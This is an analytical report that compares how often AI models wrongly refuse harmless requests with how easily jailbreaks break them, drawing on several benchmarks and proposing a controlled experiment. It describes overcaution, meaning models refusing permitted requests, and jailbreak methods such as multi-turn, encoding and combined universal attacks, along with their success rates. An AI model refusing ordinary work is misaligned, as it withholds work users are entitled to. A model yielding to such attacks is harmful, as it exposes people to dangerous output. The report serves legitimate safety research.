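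Frontier models may behave differently from Mistral 7B. They understand disguised requests better, which could help them recognise attacks but also lets them follow more elaborate ones. Their developers already use extensive safety training, and some add classifiers, so another defence has less room to improve them than it had with Mistral 7B. Attackers can also be more persistent, and *TERM* leaves to future work the adaptive and multi-turn attacks that a well-defended model most needs to withstand.

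None of these tests cover Mistral's newer and larger models, such as Mistral Large 4, so the same uncertainty applies to them. Anyone with access to Mistral's API could run a similar experiment on the models that support custom guardrails. They would send the same harmful requests, plain and disguised, with the guardrails off and then on, and include enough harmless requests to measure over-refusal.

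## Comparisons across many models: do the least refusing break most easily?

If refusing less makes a model easier to jailbreak, the models that refuse least should usually break most easily. Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 are too few to show such a pattern, and studies that give more models the same tests have conflicting results. A study of 121 models found a moderate link between refusing less and breaking more easily, but in a comparison of five, Grok refused the fewest plain requests and still resisted attacks better than three of the others.

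### OR-Bench and its plain requests

An early comparison, *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), tested 32 models on about 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 600 toxic ones. To produce the requests, the researchers had Mistral's Mixtral write toxic prompts and then rewrite them as harmless ones. They chose Mixtral partly because it had fewer safety restrictions. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was really harmless.

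Models that refused toxic requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 means both rates put the models in the same order, 0 means the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Claude models refused the most requests of both kinds, while Mistral models accepted most prompts. Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the same pattern, with later ones refusing fewer harmless requests and also fewer toxic ones.

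This correlation is roughly what we would expect if developers in 2024 differed mainly in where they set the refusal threshold. But all the toxic requests were plain, so the correlation does not show which models would withstand a jailbreak. A model can refuse every plain toxic request and still break under a jailbreak, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Cui and colleagues addressed the question more directly by running several jailbreak defences on their harmless requests. Many of the defences that blocked attacks well also made the models refuse far more harmless requests.

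### A moderate link across 121 models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured both over-refusal, using four sets of harmless requests that included OR-Bench, and jailbreak resistance, using three kinds of attack. The attacks were manipulative instructions, coded text, and a second model that kept rewriting the prompt.

Models that wrongly refused fewer harmless requests tended to be easier to jailbreak. The correlation was −0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.54 to −0.20, so the link is probably real. But it accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation in jailbreak resistance (0.39 squared).

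The table gives both scores for 12 of the 20 models with the best overall results. Higher is better in both columns.

| Model | Avoids mistaken refusals | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 94.4 | 47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.4 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.5 | 51.8 |
| Grok 4 | 88.3 | 73.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 88.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
| Phi-4 | 86.3 | 56.8 |
| Claude 4.5 | 82.3 | 98.5 |
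| Qwen3.5 27B | 79.6 | 99.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.4 | 91.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

The −0.39 for the whole set is a fairer figure than the rank correlation of −0.68 across the 20 leading models, which looks much worse for permissive models. Models qualified for the top 20 by their average over nine scores, including these two, so a model that did badly on one usually had to do well on others. Selecting models this way tends to create a negative correlation or exaggerate an existing one. Five of the 20 are Qwen3.5 models with nearly identical scores, but keeping only one of them barely changes the correlation, to −0.69.

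Models that mistakenly refused harmless requests at similar rates also differed widely in how well they resisted jailbreaks. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 were within half a point of one another on mistaken refusals, but GPT-5 was 12 to 17 points better than the two Grok models at resisting jailbreaks. Gemini 3 and Grok 3 tied on mistaken refusals but were 23 points apart on jailbreaks. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 made fewer mistaken refusals than Claude 3.5 and was much harder to break. xAI's Grok 4.1 resisted attacks far better than Grok 3 but refused more harmless requests, which is the usual trade-off.

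Over-refusal is also an imperfect measure of how permissive a developer's policy is. A developer that permits crude insults and explicit fiction may still have a model that wrongly refuses questions about chemistry. No-attack compliance reflects the policy more directly, though it also rises when the developer fails to enforce the policy.

### No-attack compliance and attack success

In January, Ma, Wang and colleagues measured how often five models refused requests and how easily jailbreaks broke them, for *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro…* (2026). They sent the models the 440 plain requests of SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of potentially unsafe instructions, and then tried 30 kinds of jailbreak on a separate set of 100 harmful requests.

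| Model | Unsafe answers, plain | Unsafe answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7.7% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.7% | 66.6% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 9.6% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.1% | 58.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39.3% | 53.6% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.05, which is practically zero. Grok gave by far the most unsafe answers to plain requests, and Ma and colleagues suggest a more permissive response policy as one possible reason. But under attack, Grok did better than every model except GPT-5.2. They write in their summary that Grok ranked last or near last on every dimension, but their attack results contradict this.

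Five models are too few to establish that there is no link, and the two columns come from different requests, so the difference between them does not show how many refusals the attacks overcame. The averages also make all five models look more resistant than they were. None of them withstood all 30 attacks on more than six of the 100 requests. Results also varied by language. Under one attack, 97 percent of Grok's answers were safe in English and 3 percent were safe in Chinese.

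Small models gave the opposite result in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which compares plain and disguised requests from AdvBench. The share of refusals unlocked is again a lower bound.

| Model | No-attack compliance | Attack success rate | Refusals unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.2% | 13.5% | 13% |
| Pangu 7B | 0.2% | 15.7% | 16% |
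| Qwen 7B | 0% | 21.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% | 24.4% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 2.7% | 48.0% | 47% |
| Pangu 7B, thinking | 25.0% | 57.9% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 64.6% | 63% |

The rank correlation between compliance without an attack and attack success rate is 0.85 here. It is still about 0.77 if the last column replaces the attack success rate, so the correlation is not due only to requests the models would have answered anyway.

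A difference in policy is an unlikely explanation, though. Pangu's no-attack compliance rose from 0.2 to 25 percent in thinking mode, and its developer presumably did not mean to permit a quarter of these requests in one mode and almost none in the other. On a list like this, answering a plain request is mostly a sign of weak safeguards, which also tend to fail under attack. Weak safeguards may also explain the results for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had an unusually high no-attack compliance of 11.67 percent in *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) and an attack success rate of 45.33 percent.

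Comparing subjects instead of models gives an intermediate result. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers eight models with downloadable weights and 11 subjects. Without an attack, the share of unsafe answers ranged from 1.6 percent for violent crime to 20.3 percent for sexual content. Under attack, it ranged from 14.8 to 22.7 percent across subjects, with violent crime at 16.7 percent and sexual content at 17.7 percent. The rank correlation between the two sets of figures is 0.48, so the models remained somewhat weaker on the subjects they refused least, but the attacks removed most of the difference between subjects.

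### The ranking depends on the attack

Cisco's May 2026 study shows how much a ranking can change when attacks continue over several turns. The company sent each of 15 proprietary models 2,006 single-turn attacks and made nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single-turn attacks and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent for multi-turn attacks. The table covers nine of the models.

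| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
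| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |

Nova 2 Lite and Grok without reasoning were almost tied on single-turn attacks, but on multi-turn attacks Nova 2 Lite was the hardest of the 15 models to break and Grok was the easiest. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.40. It would probably be higher across all 15 models, because the four Claude models missing from the table had low rates on both tests.

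A permissive policy may account for some of the single-turn successes. The content types with the highest success rates were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and a permissive developer might allow much of each. Cisco did not report results for the same requests without an attack, so nobody can subtract the answers that developers meant to allow. But policy does not explain why the models' ranking changed so much between the two tests. Gemini 3 Pro, which has no reputation for permissiveness, had the largest increase.

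DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows how misleading a single set of attacks can be. It was one of three models in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly, but FAR.AI broke it almost every time with three simple jailbreaks. MLCommons used known, fixed attacks, and a model may give fewer unsafe answers because it has learned to recognise the form of such prompts and refuse them, whatever they ask for. It may also fail to understand a disguised request, or the grader may misread the answer. MLCommons says it cannot tell from its results which of these explanations apply.

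### Turning reasoning on

In Cisco's study, the comparison between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning comes closest to an experiment. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 percent. Both settings had the same developer and presumably the same refusal policy, so a permissive policy can't explain this 45-point difference. It could still explain part of the remaining 43.5 percent.

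Another set of tests from 2026 shows that reasoning does not always help. A researcher combined several published techniques into one universal jailbreak and tried it on 23 models. The test requests came from ClearHarm, a list of 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An answer counted as a success only if a grading model judged it fully specific and convincing.

With reasoning on, the jailbreak success rate against Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from 99.4 to 23.5 percent. In the 42 cases where the model still complied, it reasoned about two and a half times as long, apparently persuading itself to answer. The rate against its successor, Kimi K3, fell from about 20 percent to zero, and K3 usually identified the prompt as a jailbreak in its reasoning. But reasoning did not protect some earlier Grok and Gemini models. The extra reasoning made Gemini 2.5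 Pro's harmful answers more detailed.

In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception to the idea that answering more plain requests makes a model easier to break. It answered 15 of the 179 requests when asked plainly, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public, and none with the jailbreak. Its developer evidently allowed some answers that the benchmark counts as harmful, but the model still detected the attack. Newer Grok models also resisted this jailbreak much better than Grok 4 had in 2025. That is weak evidence of general security, since FAR.AI found many other combinations that broke Grok 4.5, and xAI may have fixed this particular one.

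Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared reasoning and ordinary models from three families and found that whether reasoning makes a model easier to break depends on the attack. On average, attacks succeeded 42.5 percent of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5 percent against the others. But an attack that explores several branches of rewritten prompts succeeded 81.5 percent of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7 percent on DeepSeek-V3. Requests to write malicious web scripts never succeeded on R1 but succeeded 37.2 percent of the time on V3. A tester could therefore make either model look safer by choosing the attack. The pairs from the other two families differ in more than reasoning, so they are weaker evidence of its effect.

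### Other differences between the models

A more capable model can be easier or harder to break. A model has to decode an encoded request before it can answer it, so a weak model may look safe because it doesn't understand the attack. MLCommons suggests this may be why encoding tricks produced far fewer unsafe answers than role-play did. But more capable models may also be better at spotting a disguised request. In the MLCommons benchmark, unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points under attack for the three smaller models, compared with 7.6 points for all eight models. Size alone is not enough, however. Deniz and colleagues found that overall trustworthiness scores in the Qwen3.5 family rose by 14 points between the 0.8-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models, but by only three more up to 27 billion.

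The safeguards in place during a test depend on how the tester accesses the model. Deniz and colleagues left the providers' filters on, while Cisco says its results show how models behave without system prompts or content filters. In the ClearHarm tests, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned nothing for any of the 179 jailbreak attempts when reasoning was on, probably because a monitor or filter blocked them. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick, tested without such protection, answered nearly every one. Grok's filters blocked 30 to 41 percent of the plain requests but none of the jailbreak attempts.

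Grading can also distort these comparisons. When MLCommons checked its grader against human judgments, the grader wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of safe answers. It flagged only 18.65 percent of all answers under attack, so, as with the earlier MLCommons benchmark, its error rate in the benchmark must have been different and is unknown. Rankings can also depend on the number and arrangement of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing both.

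Spending on safety is probably the most important difference, and none of these studies measures it. If the companies with the strictest policies also spend the most on resisting attacks, their models would refuse more harmless requests and be harder to break. That would produce a negative correlation like the one across the 121 models even if the policy had no effect on security. Davies attributes recent gains in robustness mainly to effort and investment, and the cost of breaking the four models in FAR.AI's comparison varied more than a hundredfold. Correcting for spending statistically would require knowing how much each company spent on each safeguard, which companies don't publish.

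### A two-by-two experiment

An experimenter could avoid most of these problems by training four copies of one base model, two with a narrow refusal policy and two with a broad one. All four would get ordinary safety training, and one copy in each pair would also get strong adversarial training, which uses jailbreak attempts as training data. The experimenter would attack all four in the same ways, on requests that both policies forbid.

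The table gives invented breach rates for three possible outcomes.

| Copy | Only policy matters | Only safeguards matter | Policy matters when safeguards are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow policy, ordinary training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Broad policy, ordinary training | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| Narrow policy, adversarial training | 50% | 5% | 5% |
| Broad policy, adversarial training | 20% | 5% | 5% |

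If *b* is the breach rate, N and B stand for the narrow and broad policies, and O and A for ordinary and adversarial training, the average effect of a narrow policy is:

½[(*b*_NO − *b*_BO) + (*b*_NA − *b*_BA)]

This average is 30 points in the first outcome, zero in the second and 15 in the third. It would hide the most important feature of the third outcome, which is that a narrow policy does harm only if the safeguards are weak. Subtracting the second bracketed difference from the first shows this, since it gives zero in the first two outcomes and 30 points in the third.

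Restricting the attacks to requests that both policies forbid also keeps permitted answers from counting as jailbreaks.

A broad policy comes with more examples of refusal, so the experimenter would need to give every copy the same amount of training on the shared prohibitions. The experimenter would also need to test each copy for over-refusal. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between breach rates of 10 and 15 percent would require about 680 forbidden requests per copy, or fewer if the analysis compared the copies request by request. Repeating the training several times would show whether small changes in the training run affected the breach rate more than the policy did.

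Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Deniz and colleagues compared models trained in different ways from the same base. Training on DeepSeek-R1's answers cut one model's adversarial robustness score from 56.9 to 2.6. But that score measures whether small changes in wording make a model misjudge a text, such as mistaking a negative review for a positive one. It does not measure jailbreaks, and the training was not meant to change the refusal policy. Gupta and Tanwisuth used the system prompt to change models' priorities but did not attack the models. DeepSeek added a filter to R1 without changing the model itself.

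Zhang and colleagues came closest to this design when they reduced mistaken refusals in copies of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 that had been defended against jailbreaks. Mistral became much easier to jailbreak, but Llama did not. Because every copy had the defence, the experiment doesn't show what happens in models without strong safeguards. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests without removing any prohibition, which is a milder change than adopting a narrow policy.
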